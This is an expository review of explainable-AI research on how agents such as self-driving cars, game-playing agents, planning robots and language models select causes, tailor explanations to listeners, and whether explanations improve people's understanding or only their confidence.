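Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky studied how people imagine alternatives using a story in which a truck kills a Mr. Jones on his drive home. One version mentions that he took an unusual route, and another that he set off earlier than usual. When people completed a sentence beginning "If only", they were more likely to change whichever detail their version described as unusual. People who imagined themselves as relatives of the truck's driver more often changed something the driver had done.

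People can rank a deliberate act above an unusual event as a cause. In another story, a Mr. Bianchi comes home late and finds his wife unconscious, and she later dies. Heavy traffic had delayed him, and he had also stopped at a bar. When imagining how things could have gone differently, most people changed his decision to stop, regardless of where it came in the order of events or whether it was unusual for him.

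The criteria can favour different causes. The slowing car and the free lane were equally necessary, but only the slowing car was abnormal. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern quantify necessity by giving a cause a responsibility of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause. Suppose a bus further ahead was also slowing, and either vehicle alone would have made the self-driving car change lanes. The bus would have to be removed before the lane change depended on the car ahead, so N is 1 and the car's responsibility is 1/2.

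Miller reports that this formula predicted people's judgments well in an experiment on who was responsible for a team's result. But the formula doesn't settle the original question, because without the bus, the slowing car and the free lane each have a responsibility of 1.

### Imagining what else could have happened

*Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection* (Quillien and Lucas, 2023) proposes a reason why one necessary cause can seem more important than another. In this account, people imagine other ways the situation could have gone, especially ways that were likely beforehand and close to what happened. They then favour causes that vary with the outcome across these possibilities, which often amounts to calculating a correlation. Researchers call this the counterfactual effect size model, after the statistical term for how strongly one thing influences another.

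Imagining several possibilities is important for ranking causes. If someone changes only one thing at a time, lightning and oxygen look equally important, since the forest wouldn't have burned without either. Lightning looks more important when other conditions vary too, because most days have plenty of oxygen and no fire, while a day with lightning is much more likely to end in one. A free left lane is like the oxygen, since the lane is often free when the self-driving car stays where it is.

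Quillien and Lucas think people favour such causes because those causes generalise. Someone who wants to predict or prevent the next forest fire learns more from hearing about the lightning. Quillien called these causes "portable" in an earlier version of the theory, *When do we think that X caused Y?* (2020).

A simple game shows how the calculation works. Alice draws one ball from each of two boxes and wins if both are coloured. The first box has one green ball and nine black ones, and the second has four blue and six black. She draws the green ball and a blue one. If a cause has probability p, and the other cause it needs has probability q, its correlation with winning is

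r = √( q(1 − p) / (1 − pq) ).

At the real odds, the correlation is 0.61 for the green ball and 0.25 for the blue one. But the rounds people imagine should also resemble the one Alice played. If the odds they imagine are halfway between the real odds and certainty, the chance of green rises to 55% and blue to 70%, and the correlations become 0.72 and 0.52. The rarer draw still counts for more, so in this game the calculation produces the preference for abnormal causes without a separate rule.

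Quillien and Lucas found that their model fitted data from past experiments, but so did some rival models. They ran four new experiments, in which their model did better. A later test was less conclusive. In *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*, Rehder, Zheng and colleagues taught 47 students how four hormones affect one another in mice, then asked how much one hormone was responsible for another in particular mice. Quillien and Lucas's model and a new variant of it fitted best, and one or the other was the best match for about 70% of the students. None of the models predicted the full range of the students' judgments.

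### Rewind, simulate and rank

Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, turned this theory into a program called CEMA, which explains the decisions of a simulated self-driving car. CEMA doesn't require a diagram of what causes what. It needs only a simulator that can continue a traffic scene in many plausible ways. When a passenger asks about the lane change, the program takes these steps:

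1. **Rewind.** It returns to a moment before the lane change. To find out how other vehicles influenced the car, it goes back to the start of the car's previous action. To find the purpose, it goes back only to just before the lane change.
2. **Simulate.** It runs the scene forward 100 times. Each time, it draws a destination and route for every other vehicle from the predictions of the car's own planning software, and the planner works out what the car does.
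3. **Record.** For each run, it notes whether the car changed lanes, what the other vehicles did, and how well the car did on measures such as journey time, acceleration and collisions.
4. **Rank.** It compares the runs in which the car changed lanes with those in which it didn't.

In an invented example with ten simulated worlds, changing lanes always gets the car to its destination in 40 seconds. Staying in the right-hand lane takes 60 seconds behind a slowing car and 40 seconds otherwise.

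| | Car ahead slows | Van parked by the road | Average journey time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five worlds where the car changes lanes | 4 | 3 | 40 seconds |
| Five worlds where it stays in its lane | 1 | 3 | 44 seconds |
| Correlation with changing lanes | 0.6 | 0 | |

For the car ahead, the correlation is (4 × 4 − 1 × 1) / √(5 × 5 × 5 × 5) = 0.6. The van is there equally often whether or not the car changes lanes, so its correlation is zero. A mechanistic explanation would therefore include the slowing car and leave out the van. But ten worlds are too few to rely on, because chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 4 to 1 about one time in five.

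CEMA ranks features by their weights in a logistic regression, a statistical model that predicts from all the features together whether the car changes lanes, rather than calculating a separate correlation for each feature. It also splits each run at the moment the action starts. In one of the researchers' scenarios, another car overtakes the self-driving car, cuts in, and then slows down. If CEMA averaged that car's speed over the whole run, the fast and slow periods could cancel out.

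To explain an action's purpose, CEMA takes the average result in worlds with the action and subtracts the average in worlds without it. In the example, journeys with the lane change are 4 seconds shorter on average. If nobody crashes in any of the ten worlds, the difference for avoiding a collision is zero. CEMA therefore explains that the car changed lanes to arrive sooner.

The purpose is right, but the 4-second figure understates the benefit, since changing lanes saves 20 seconds whenever the car ahead slows. The worlds where the car stayed in its lane mostly had a clear road ahead, so it lost very little time by staying. Gyevnar and colleagues took this subtraction from randomised trials, where chance decides who gets a treatment, but here the planner decides whether to change lanes in response to the traffic. A large enough distortion could rank the wrong purpose first. The ranking also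 makes sense only if seconds, collisions and acceleration are on comparable scales.

Finally, software turns the top causes into a sentence. Asked about a lane change like this one, CEMA first answered that the maneuver would "decrease the time to the goal". In reply to further questions, it added that the other vehicle would be slower and would decelerate and turn right. The researchers translated the passenger's questions into the program's format by hand.

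### How well the driving system works

Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA on four scenarios: the lane change, a right turn at a junction, a roundabout, and merging onto a busy road. The causes it selected agreed with explanations the planner's designers had already published. This is good evidence that the method recovers the intended reasons, though two of those designers also developed CEMA.

To make the test harder, the researchers put 20 vehicles into the lane-change scenario, which produced 180 features. Most of these had no influence on the self-driving car, but with only 100 simulated worlds, a few would probably correlate with the lane change by chance. CEMA still identified the same main causes. It also ranked them correctly with far fewer simulations, although its estimates were less certain.

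The researchers then made the predictions about other vehicles less accurate. The planner sometimes gives a possible route a probability of almost zero, so CEMA replaces each probability θ with

(θ + α) / (1 + dα),

where d is the number of routes and α is usually 0.1. If a vehicle has three possible routes, one with a probability of zero gets about 8%. Gyevnar and colleagues raised α until all the routes were almost equally likely, and the weights of the causes hardly changed. This shows that CEMA can tolerate poor estimates of how likely each route is. The test didn't cover a simulator that leaves out a route altogether or gets the physics of braking wrong.

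For the user study, the researchers chose 25 of the best human-written explanations for each scenario from the HEADD driving dataset and added five from CEMA. Another 200 people then rated samples of these on a five-point scale. When CEMA's explanations were unmarked, people rated them about 0.2 points higher than the human ones, a statistically significant difference. The difference was not significant when the survey showed CEMA's explanations in bold and labeled them as generated by the car.

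The human responses were a demanding standard in one way, because the researchers had kept only those they considered high quality. But the researchers also wanted variety and had not always asked people why the car acted as it did, so a good description of the car's actions could still score poorly as an explanation.

Half the participants answered questions about their trust in self-driving cars before they saw the explanations, and half afterwards. The second group's trust was 0.11 points higher on a five-point scale. They had read a mixture of human and computer-generated explanations, so the difference can't be attributed to CEMA alone. As with the later ratings of human-written driving explanations, the researchers didn't test whether anyone could predict the car's behaviour better.

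### Causal chains in a game

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) tested whether explanations helped people predict an agent's actions. The agents had learned by trial and error to play a simplified version of StarCraft II, a game in which players construct buildings, train soldiers and attack each other. The explanation method selects causes by their position in a chain of effects instead of ranking them by strength.

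A person first draws a diagram with arrows showing which quantities in the game affect which others, and labels each arrow with an action. For example, an arrow labeled "build supply depot" runs from the number of workers to the number of supply depots. While the agent trains, software learns an equation for each arrow from the agent's recorded experience. The equation for the depot arrow estimates how many depots the agent will have after building, given its number of workers. The researchers call the diagram and its equations an action influence model.

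To explain an action, the program follows the arrows from the action's immediate effect to the quantities that earn a reward. The whole chain is a complete explanation, but a long chain could overwhelm people, so the program gives a "minimally complete" explanation with only the first and last links. Suppose a chain runs from workers to depots, then to barracks, soldiers and destroyed enemy buildings. If someone asks why the agent built a depot, the program would give workers and depots as the immediate reason and soldiers and destroyed buildings as the longer-term one, leaving out the barracks.

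When someone asks why the agent didn't take a different action, the program also works out the chain for that action and reports where the two chains differ. In one example, the agent had built a supply depot instead of barracks. It had one depot, and the best number according to the equations was three. The explanation was that the agent needed more depots to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

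These explanations are only as faithful as the equations they are based on. The researchers tested the equations by using them to predict the agent's next action. The predictions were right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft, but at most 56.9% of the time for a simulated two-legged walker, whose continuous movements the method can't handle well.

In the human study, 120 people watched clips of the StarCraft agent and asked "why" and "why not" questions about it. They then predicted what the agent would do next in eight new clips. They got two points for a right answer, one for "I don't know" and none for a wrong answer, so the maximum was 16.

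| Explanation during training | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal chain | 10.90 |
| Causal chain with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Which quantity the action would probably increase | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

People who got the ordinary causal chains scored significantly higher than those who got no explanation (p = 0.006) and those who heard only which quantity would increase (p = 0.034). People who got the more detailed chains didn't score significantly higher than either group. Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so the group without explanations had learned very little that helped them predict the agent. When Madumal and colleagues gave no points for "I don't know", the averages barely changed.

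The causal explanations therefore improved prediction, at least in a small version of one game. Some of the gain may have come simply from naming the agent's goal, which the explanations about a single quantity didn't do. The groups didn't differ significantly in how much they trusted the agent.

A follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), raises doubts about dropping the middle of the chain. Thirty people wrote 240 explanations of the StarCraft agent's behaviour, and most mentioned a later action that the current one would make possible, for example that the agent was training soldiers in order to attack. The participants had just predicted the agent's next action, which may have prompted them to think about future actions. Still, explanations that included such actions got better results than two other kinds of explanation in a test with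 90 people and three scenarios.

### Removing redundant actions from a history

A cause may also lie in the agent's own earlier actions. Liu and Belle (2025), in *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus*, use logic to find which part of an action history was responsible for an outcome. Their method requires no probabilities, but it does need exact rules for when each action is possible and what it changes. It looks for the shortest opening part of the history that meets two conditions:

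- The outcome is true at the end of that part and stays true for the rest of the history.
- If that part had not happened, the later actions that were still possible would not have produced the outcome.

In Liu and Belle's example, a robot picks up a fragile object, drops it, and then picks up a second object. The cause of the first object being broken is that the robot picked it up and dropped it. The method removes the action of picking up the second object because the first was already broken by then, and picking up the second wouldn't have broken it.

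This works less well when two sequences of actions could each have produced the outcome. Suppose the robot picks up both objects, and the question is why it is holding something. Picking up the first was enough, but without that action the robot would still be holding the second. The definition therefore treats both actions as the cause. Only the first would count under an earlier definition by Batusov and Soutchanski, which accounts for the order of events.

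In a longer history, the robot breaks the fragile object as before, then picks up the second object, cools it until it is brittle, and drops it too. If someone asks why at least one object is broken, the cause includes picking up the second object but not cooling or dropping it. Without the first two actions, the robot would still have broken the second object, so the cause must also include enough of the later actions that removing them would keep that object intact. Liu and Belle accept that this seems counterintuitive.

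The method also always keeps the beginning of the history. If the robot had picked up the second object before touching the first, that irrelevant action would stay in the explanation. The method is therefore better at removing irrelevant actions that come after the damage than those that come before it. A simulator could handle both by leaving out one action at a time, but this would still be unreliable when two sequences each produce the outcome.

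### Where ranking goes wrong

A ranking of causes describes simulated worlds, which may not resemble the real one. CEMA has an advantage because it simulates with the car's own planner. If the planner wrongly predicts that another driver will turn, that prediction is still part of why the car acted, and the simulations will include it. An agent that runs on a neural network may have no such planner, so someone has to build a substitute. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026) describes a method whose substitute is a simpler model that imitates the agent's controller. The explanations could be wrong wherever the model imitates the controller poorly.

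The designers also decide which causes the program can rank. CEMA's features describe how vehicles move, for example whether they stop, accelerate or turn. If a car changed lanes to avoid a pothole, no feature would represent the pothole. The program would still produce a ranking, and a passing vehicle could come first because its movement happened to vary with the lane change. Adding more features makes it less likely that the real cause is left out, but makes chance correlations more likely.

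When two causes always occur together, an engineer can't tell from observation alone which one affected the outcome. Suppose the car ahead indicates in exactly the five simulated worlds where it slows down. Indicating and slowing then have the same correlation of 0.6 with the lane change. A regression may split the weight between them, which could rank both below a less important cause. The engineer could find out which one matters by simulating worlds where the car ahead indicates without slowing and worlds where it slows without indicating.

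A feature can also correlate with an action because the action caused it. One feature CEMA uses is whether another vehicle is slower than the self-driving car. The self-driving car can speed up after changing lanes, which makes the car it left behind relatively slow. Some of the correlation would then come from the lane change itself. Features measured before the action avoid this problem, but they can't capture what the planner expected to happen next.

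The ranking gives no weight to conditions that never vary. If the left lane is free in all ten worlds, that fact can't help predict when the car changes lanes. Leaving it out usually suits a passenger, but would not suit an engineer who wants to know everything the manoeuvre depended on.

Rare events are a bigger problem because they may be what the listener is asking about. Suppose the car ahead slowed because a tyre burst, and this happens in one simulated world in 1,000. A set of 100 simulations has about a 90% chance of containing no burst tyre. Quillien and Lucas's model handles rare events better because the possibilities people imagine stay close to what happened. CEMA, by contrast, gives no extra weight to the events that followed the point to which it rewinds the scene. Its adjusted probabilities also cover only the routes and destinations that the planner already considers.

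An investigator could add a burst tyre to half of the simulated worlds and see how much more often the car changes lanes in that half. This would show whether the tyre mattered, but its place in the ranking would be harder to interpret, because a correlation depends partly on how common the cause is, and the investigator would have chosen that frequency.

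## Leaving out what the listener already knows

An explanation can leave out a cause that strongly affected the outcome if the listener already knows about it. Suppose a self-driving car changes lanes because the car ahead slowed down. A passenger who was watching the road gains nothing from hearing this, but one who was reading may need to be told. Under Grice's maxim of quantity, a speaker should say neither too much nor too little. The right amount depends on what the listener already knows, so an agent that follows the maxim needs some way to estimate that.

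### Comparing two models of the task

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an agent should compare its own model of the task with the listener's. Each model contains the starting situation, the goal, and the conditions, effects and cost of every action. The agent then explains only the differences that make its plan look wrong to the listener.

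In this approach, a plan looks right if the listener can't think of a cheaper one. C(π, M) is the cost of plan π in model M. It is the sum of the costs of the plan's actions, or infinity if the plan wouldn't reach the goal. C*(M) is the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. The agent has chosen a plan that is cheapest in its own model, but the listener is puzzled because

C(π, M_listener) > C*(M_listener).

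An explanation is a set of corrections that turns the listener's model into an updated one, M_new. The explanation is:

- **complete** if C(π, M_new) = C*(M_new), so that no plan now looks cheaper
- **minimally complete** if no other complete explanation has fewer corrections
- **monotonic** if it is complete and would stay complete whatever further corrections the listener received

Every correction has to agree with the agent's own model. Chakraborti and colleagues note that without this requirement, the agent could deceive people with explanations that contradict that model.

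Software can find a minimally complete explanation by starting from the listener's model and trying single corrections, then pairs, and so on, until the agent's plan is optimal in the corrected model. It can find the shortest monotonic explanation by starting from the agent's model and looking for the largest set of differences between the two models that it can safely leave uncorrected.

### Why the shortest explanation can collapse

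The original example is Fetch, a wheeled robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Tucking in the arm also lowers the torso. To carry a block to another place, Fetch picks it up, tucks in its arm, moves, and puts the block down. At first, the listener doesn't know that moving requires a tucked arm, that it requires a lowered torso, or that tucking in the arm also lowers the torso. The table shows what happens as they learn these facts one at a time, with every action weighted equally.

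| The listener learns that… | Cheapest plan in their model | How the robot's plan looks |
|---|---|---|
| (Nothing yet) | Pick up, move, put down | One step too long |
| Moving requires a tucked arm | Pick up, tuck, move, put down | Right |
| Moving also requires a lowered torso | Pick up, tuck, crouch, move, put down | Impossible, because a step is missing |
| Tucking the arm lowers the torso | Pick up, tuck, move, put down | Right |

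The fact that moving requires a tucked arm is a minimally complete explanation by itself, but it isn't monotonic, because the robot's plan stops making sense when the listener also learns that moving requires a lowered torso.

Chakraborti and colleagues give a monotonic explanation with two facts: moving requires a lowered torso, and tucking the arm lowers it. Nothing else the listener learns about the robot can then make the plan look wrong. But the listener still would not know why the robot tucked in its arm instead of crouching, because crouching would seem to work just as well. The definition of completeness allows another plan to look equally good. A better explanation is that moving requires a tucked arm and that tucking the arm lowers the torso. This explanation is also monotonic, is no longer than the first, and rules out crouching alone.

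The amount an explanation can leave out varies with the task. Chakraborti and colleagues created artificial listeners by deleting parts of the agent's model at random. When the listener's model had ten errors, a minimally complete explanation corrected two or three of them in block-stacking problems and one or two in problems about a rover. In delivery problems with five errors, it had to correct four or five. Searching for a minimally complete explanation took nearly two hours for two of the block-stacking problems.

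### Correcting a commander's map

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) tested the approach on people in a simulated search-and-rescue mission. A robot inside a damaged building knew which paths were blocked, but its commander outside had an older map.

In the first experiment, 22 people took the robot's role and explained 12 plans by marking corrections on the commander's map. Twelve participants only had to show that each plan would work and was the best available, and they mostly marked every difference between the robot's map and the commander's. The other ten also had to use as little information as possible, and they mostly gave minimally complete explanations. People can therefore produce such explanations, but this group did so because of the instructions. The maps differed in only a few places and there was no time limit, so marking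 everything was easy.

Some participants wrote notes comparing the plan's cost with that of other routes, which suggests they didn't think the corrections were enough. Others left out facts the commander could infer. For example, a commander who has seen the robot go through a corridor knows that rubble isn't blocking it. An explanation given after an action can therefore be shorter than one given beforehand.

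In the second experiment, 27 people played the commander and judged whether each of the robot's plans was the best or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for requesting an explanation. Those who requested an explanation were right in the great majority of cases. This shows that people can use corrections to a map, but Chakraborti and colleagues didn't compare their success with that of people who had no explanation, or test monotonic explanations.

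When the plan was already the best one on the commander's own map, people still asked for an explanation about a third of the time. In theory they needed none, but that assumes the listener can find the best plan as well as the robot can. A person may know every relevant fact and still not see that the plan is best. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, suggest showing such a person a specific alternative that is worse.

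A robot can also avoid explaining itself by doing what the commander expects, but this raised the cost of its plans. The robot's best plans had a cost of 5.5 on average and needed 2.5 corrections. Compromise plans with one correction had a cost of 8.5, and plans that needed no corrections had a cost of 16.

### When the agent misjudges the listener

In these experiments, the robot knew exactly what was on the commander's map. A real agent has to guess what the listener believes. If it guesses wrong, it will tell them things they already know or leave out something they need.

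Underestimating what the listener knows can mislead them as well as waste their time. Suppose the listener already knows that moving requires a lowered torso, but Fetch thinks they don't and tells them only that moving requires a tucked arm. The listener now expects Fetch to tuck in its arm and then crouch, so the explanation makes a sensible plan look faulty. A monotonic explanation would have prevented this because it works whichever other facts the listener already knows. It doesn't protect against false beliefs that the robot never considered.

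Sreedharan and colleagues let the agent mark parts of the listener's model as uncertain. With four uncertain facts, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible listeners, and the agent looks for one explanation that would make its plan look right to all of them. To avoid checking all 16, it builds one model in which the uncertain facts make the goal as easy as possible to reach and another in which they make it as hard as possible. If the plan works in the hardest model and is optimal in the easiest, it is optimal for every possible listener.

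An explanation that suits every possible listener will tell some of them what they already know. In one example, the agent gives a commander three facts, one of which the commander already knew. Sreedharan and colleagues think such repetition could annoy people and reduce their trust. They propose that the agent first ask a question, such as whether the commander knows that a certain path has collapsed. If the commander says yes, the agent may not need to explain anything. Asking works best when one answer reveals much of what the listener knows, since a listener might prefer hearing a redundant sentence to answering five questions.

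### Explaining only what is surprising

Wang and colleagues used a much simpler model of what the listener expects. They first surveyed 33 people from academic institutions about a kitchen robot. Each person read at least three of six scenarios in which the robot did something unexpected, such as driving to the dishwasher before collecting the cups. Participants rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation.

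Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3 (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.6). If half the people at one level of surprise want an explanation, about 77% of those at the next level will. The 120 responses came from only 33 people, so the interval is probably too narrow. All the scenarios were meant to be surprising, so the survey provides little evidence about routine actions.

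People then rated six explanations of each action from 1 (not useful at all) to 5 (very useful).

| Content of the explanation | Average usefulness |
|---|---|
| Key contextual factors | 4.38 |
| Key contextual factors and a redundant action | 4.06 |
| Many of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
| Many of the robot's current intentions | 3.34 |
| The high-level goal | 1.59 |
| The unexpected action itself | 1.53 |

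The key contextual factors are the beliefs or conditions behind the robot's current plan, such as the dishwasher being shut. Stating the high-level goal was hardly more useful than restating the action. The user in the dishwasher scenario had set the task and so already knew the goal, which fits the earlier evidence that naming a goal the listener knows helps little.

Wang and colleagues conclude that explanations should be concise, but the ratings suggest that leaving out the important fact is a much worse mistake than adding unimportant ones. Including a redundant action lowered the average rating by only 0.3 points, and they report no statistical test of that difference. Even the explanations that listed many beliefs scored more than two points higher than those that gave only the goal.

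They then wrote two rules for BDI robots. The rule for detecting surprise gives each action a set of next actions that the user would expect. When the robot adopts a plan, it checks the steps in order. If a step isn't in the set for the step before it, the robot marks it for explanation and adds it to that set. If the sets start out empty, the robot explains each new pair of actions once. A programmer can reduce the number of explanations by entering common pairs in advance, such as opening a door and going through it. Each user can also have their own sets, so the robot can explain why it is going to the kitchen to others in the house but not to the person who asked it to clean there.

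This rule can fail to produce an explanation when the user needs one. Once the robot has explained why it drove to the dishwasher, it treats that pair of actions as expected, even if it later goes there for a different reason. It also updates the set when it marks the step, even if the user wasn't in the room to hear the explanation. As written, the rule compares only steps within the same plan, so it never checks a plan's first step. The drive to the dishwasher is probably the first step of the smaller plan to open the door, so the rule would probably miss the action that puzzled the user. Comparing the first step with the last action of the previous plan would solve this.

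To choose what to say, the robot collects the conditions of its current plan and of any larger plans that contain it. It then looks ahead to the first step that will change one of those conditions. The explanation consists of the conditions and the steps up to that point. In the kitchen, the important condition is that the dishwasher is shut, and the steps are driving to it and opening the door. The robot could say, "The dishwasher is shut, so I'm going to open it."

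The content rule does not depend on what the user knows, so even someone who had just shut the dishwasher would be told that its door is shut. The explanation would also leave out the fact that the robot can't open the door while holding cups, unless the programmer had made this a condition of one of the plans. Without that fact, it still seems quicker to collect the cups first and open the door on the way back. Model reconciliation would include that fact and would not mention the shut door to a user who already knew about it. But it needs a model of everything the user believes about the task, while Wang and colleagues' rule for surprise needs only a list of actions. Wang and colleagues ran their rules in a simulated household robot and did not test them on people.

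### Filtering messages from drones

Saying too much is a bigger problem when one person supervises many agents. In *Human-agent Explainability*, Mualla, Tchappi and colleagues showed 27 students a simulation of drones delivering packages. Eleven saw no explanations. Eight saw every message from the drones, such as "Package 4 is damaged. I can't deliver it". For the other eight, an assistant program removed messages below a certain priority. The drones set the priorities without any model of what the students knew.

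Students who saw explanations rated their understanding higher than those who saw none (medians of 4 and 3 out of 5, p = 0.018). Mualla and colleagues had predicted that filtering the explanations would improve understanding, but the results show only that it reduced the feeling of having too much to read. In a busy scene with ten drones, students who saw every message agreed more than those who saw filtered messages that there were too many details (medians of 3.5 and 2.5, p = 0.044). But they also tended to agree more that watching the simulation once was enough to understand it (medians of 4 and 3, p = 0.058).

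*The Quest of Parsimonious XAI* (Mualla, Tchappi and colleagues, 2021) compared three kinds of filtering on 90 people, 30 in each group. One group had the same fixed filter as before. Another had an adaptive filter, which removed more messages when there were many. The third had the adaptive filter and also got contrastive explanations when something unusual happened.

| | Fixed filter | Adaptive filter | Adaptive filter with contrastive explanations |
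|---|---|---|---|
| Own understanding, out of 5 | 3.23 | 3.77 | 4.23 |
| Busiest scene had enough detail, out of 5 | 2.57 | 3.53 | 3.57 |
| Average estimate of packages delivered (true number: 30) | 15.0 | 20.1 | 24.1 |
| Average estimate of problems (true number: 12) | 3.3 | 6.1 | 7.9 |

Mualla and colleagues compared the versions in pairs on six questions about understanding and detail. The adaptive filter combined with contrastive explanations scored significantly higher than the fixed filter on all six, and the adaptive filter alone did so on three. The two adaptive versions didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that contrastive explanations helped. There was also no clear effect on trust.

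The fixed filter may have removed too much, since people who had it were the least likely to think that the busiest scene had enough detail. Their estimates of how much had happened were also the least accurate. Those estimates show what people noticed, but not whether they understood the drones' reasons. Neither experiment supports a general preference for shorter explanations. The 2021 study had no group that saw every message, so it can't show whether any of the filters was better than no filter.

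### Letting the listener ask

An agent can avoid much of the guesswork about what the listener knows by giving a short answer and letting them ask for more. Wang and colleagues mention Louise Dennis and Nir Oren's work on explaining BDI agents through dialogue as an example of research that can expose where beliefs differ. In a dialogue, the agent doesn't need a complete model of the listener in advance, because it can learn what they are missing from their questions.

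Listeners can also choose the level of detail. *A Multi-level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agents* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to turn an agent's log into an account at one of three levels. Developers can read about events in the program, such as the selection of a plan. Designers can read about beliefs, goals and intentions. End users would read about the task and what the system is supposed to do for them. A user could pick an event at any level and ask what caused it. The prototype has only the first two levels, so it still lacks the one most people would need. To build that level, someone has to supply knowledge about the task that the log doesn't contain.

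*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler et al., 2026) describes a system that lets people discuss a plan in ordinary English. A language model translates the user's question into a formal one, planning software works out the answer, and a language model translates the answer into English. In one example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a sports match. The plan can't include both cooking and the match because both are in the evening. If the current plan includes the match and the parent asks how to find time to cook, the system replies that they would need to cancel the match. It doesn't mention the shopping, which isn't part of the conflict. If the parent then asks a follow-up question that uses the word "it", the system can work out what "it" refers to from the earlier conversation.

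The planning software supplies the reason, so the language model doesn't have to invent one, but the model can still make translation errors. If it misinterprets the parent's question, the parent may get a correct answer to a different question.

In a pilot study, Fouilhé and colleagues found that users without expertise often struggled to think of questions. They used the explanations less than intended and asked only a narrow range of questions. The researchers therefore added a language model that suggests relevant questions. This helps users with wording, but the system again has to do some guessing about what they want to know.

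Dialogue works only if the listener realises they are missing something. A person steering the Fetch robot may think tucking its arm is unnecessary, skip the step without asking, and make the robot fall over. The robot should mention this requirement without being asked, even if the person might already know it.

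## Whether explanations improve understanding or only confidence

A person steering the Fetch robot may feel that they understand it and still make it fall over. An explanation can make this problem worse if it raises their confidence without giving them information they can use. Many studies can't detect this because they measure only people's opinions of an explanation.

### What the studies measure

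| Measure | Typical question | What a good result means | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking | Which explanation do you prefer? | People would probably choose to read it | Whether they learn anything from it |
| Felt understanding | Do you understand why the agent did this? | They no longer feel puzzled | Whether they are right |
| Trust | Do you trust the agent? | They are willing to rely on it | Whether it deserves their trust |
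| Tested understanding | What will it do next? Is this result wrong? Would you overrule it? | They can predict or check the agent in cases like these | Whether they could do so in other cases, or would bother to |

Many researchers measure the first three with rating scales by Robert Hoffman and colleagues. On one scale, people rate how much they agree with statements about an explanation, such as that it is satisfying or has enough detail. Another scale measures trust. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* uses both. The scales are quick to use, and their results are easy to compare across studies. Researchers can also use them to identify explanations that people find tiresome and may stop reading.

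People's own ratings are a poor guide to what they have learned. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) tested whether people could work out an agent's goal from explanations of its behaviour. Their accuracy didn't correlate with how easy they found the task or how well they thought they understood, and they overestimated their ability to identify the goal.

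Tests of understanding also differ in what they measure. Madumal and colleagues asked people to predict a StarCraft agent's next action, but someone could learn to predict an agent's mistakes without recognising them as mistakes. A supervisor deciding when to overrule an agent needs to recognise its mistakes.

### Predicting a language model from its explanations

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, measured both confidence and prediction. GPT-4 answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and explained its answers. The researchers then changed each question in several ways, for instance from "Do all birds fly?" to "Do some birds fly?" They showed 28 volunteers the original question, GPT-4's answer and a changed question, and asked them to predict how GPT-4 would answer the changed question, even if they disagreed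 with that answer. The volunteers predicted first without GPT-4's explanation of its original answer and then with it.

The volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5 after they saw the explanations. Their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, where random guessing would score 50%, and a gain that small could easily be due to chance. Some of the extra confidence may also have come from thinking longer about the question, since the explanation always came second.

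Explanations seemed to help when they stated a rule that also applied to the changed question. In other cases, a plausible detail misled people. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as an explanation that was persuasive but didn't determine the model's next answer.

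Hong and Roth are more positive about the explanations than these figures suggest, partly because they also had language models make the predictions. Explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger model's by about 15. But on the questions the volunteers answered, a model's prediction matched the person's only about 60% of the time, so language models are a poor substitute for people in this kind of test.

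### Preferred explanations and effective ones

People may learn most from the explanation they like least. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) trained three simulated cars to prioritize different things: changing lanes, driving fast and staying in the right-hand lane. People had to work out which of two things each car prioritized more.

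One explanation was a video that showed what the car did alongside what would have happened if it had taken its second choice. Another was a bar chart of how much reward of each type the car expected from its action. Some people got both, and a comparison group saw only clips of the car driving.

| Explanation | Correct answers, first study (115 people) | Correct answers, second study (49 people) |
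|---|---|---|
| Driving clips only | 31% | Not tested |
| Video of the alternative | 42% | 40% |
| Bar chart | 45% | 48% |
| Both | 64% | 63% |

In the second study, everyone saw all three explanations and ranked them. Of the 49 participants, 28 ranked the video first and 26 ranked the combination last. One of them called the combination "too confusing for me". Satisfaction ratings didn't differ significantly in either study. In the first study, people who saw only driving clips gave the highest average rating, 5.4 out of 7, although they got the fewest answers right.

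People in the second study always saw the combination last, so practice may have helped them and tiredness may have annoyed them. Practice can't explain the result of the first study, where each person saw only one kind of explanation and the combination did just as well.

Designers can instead optimize explanations directly for good decisions. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked people whether short texts were written by a human or an AI. With explanations from leading language models, people were right 51.3% of the time. The researchers used 21,263 of these decisions to train a program that predicts how a person will decide after reading a text and an explanation. They then trained a language model to write explanations that the program predicted would lead to correct decisions. In a new experiment, people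 who read these explanations were right 63.8% of the time, at least 8 percentage points more often than with any of the alternatives, which included a model trained on human preferences.

### Empty explanations

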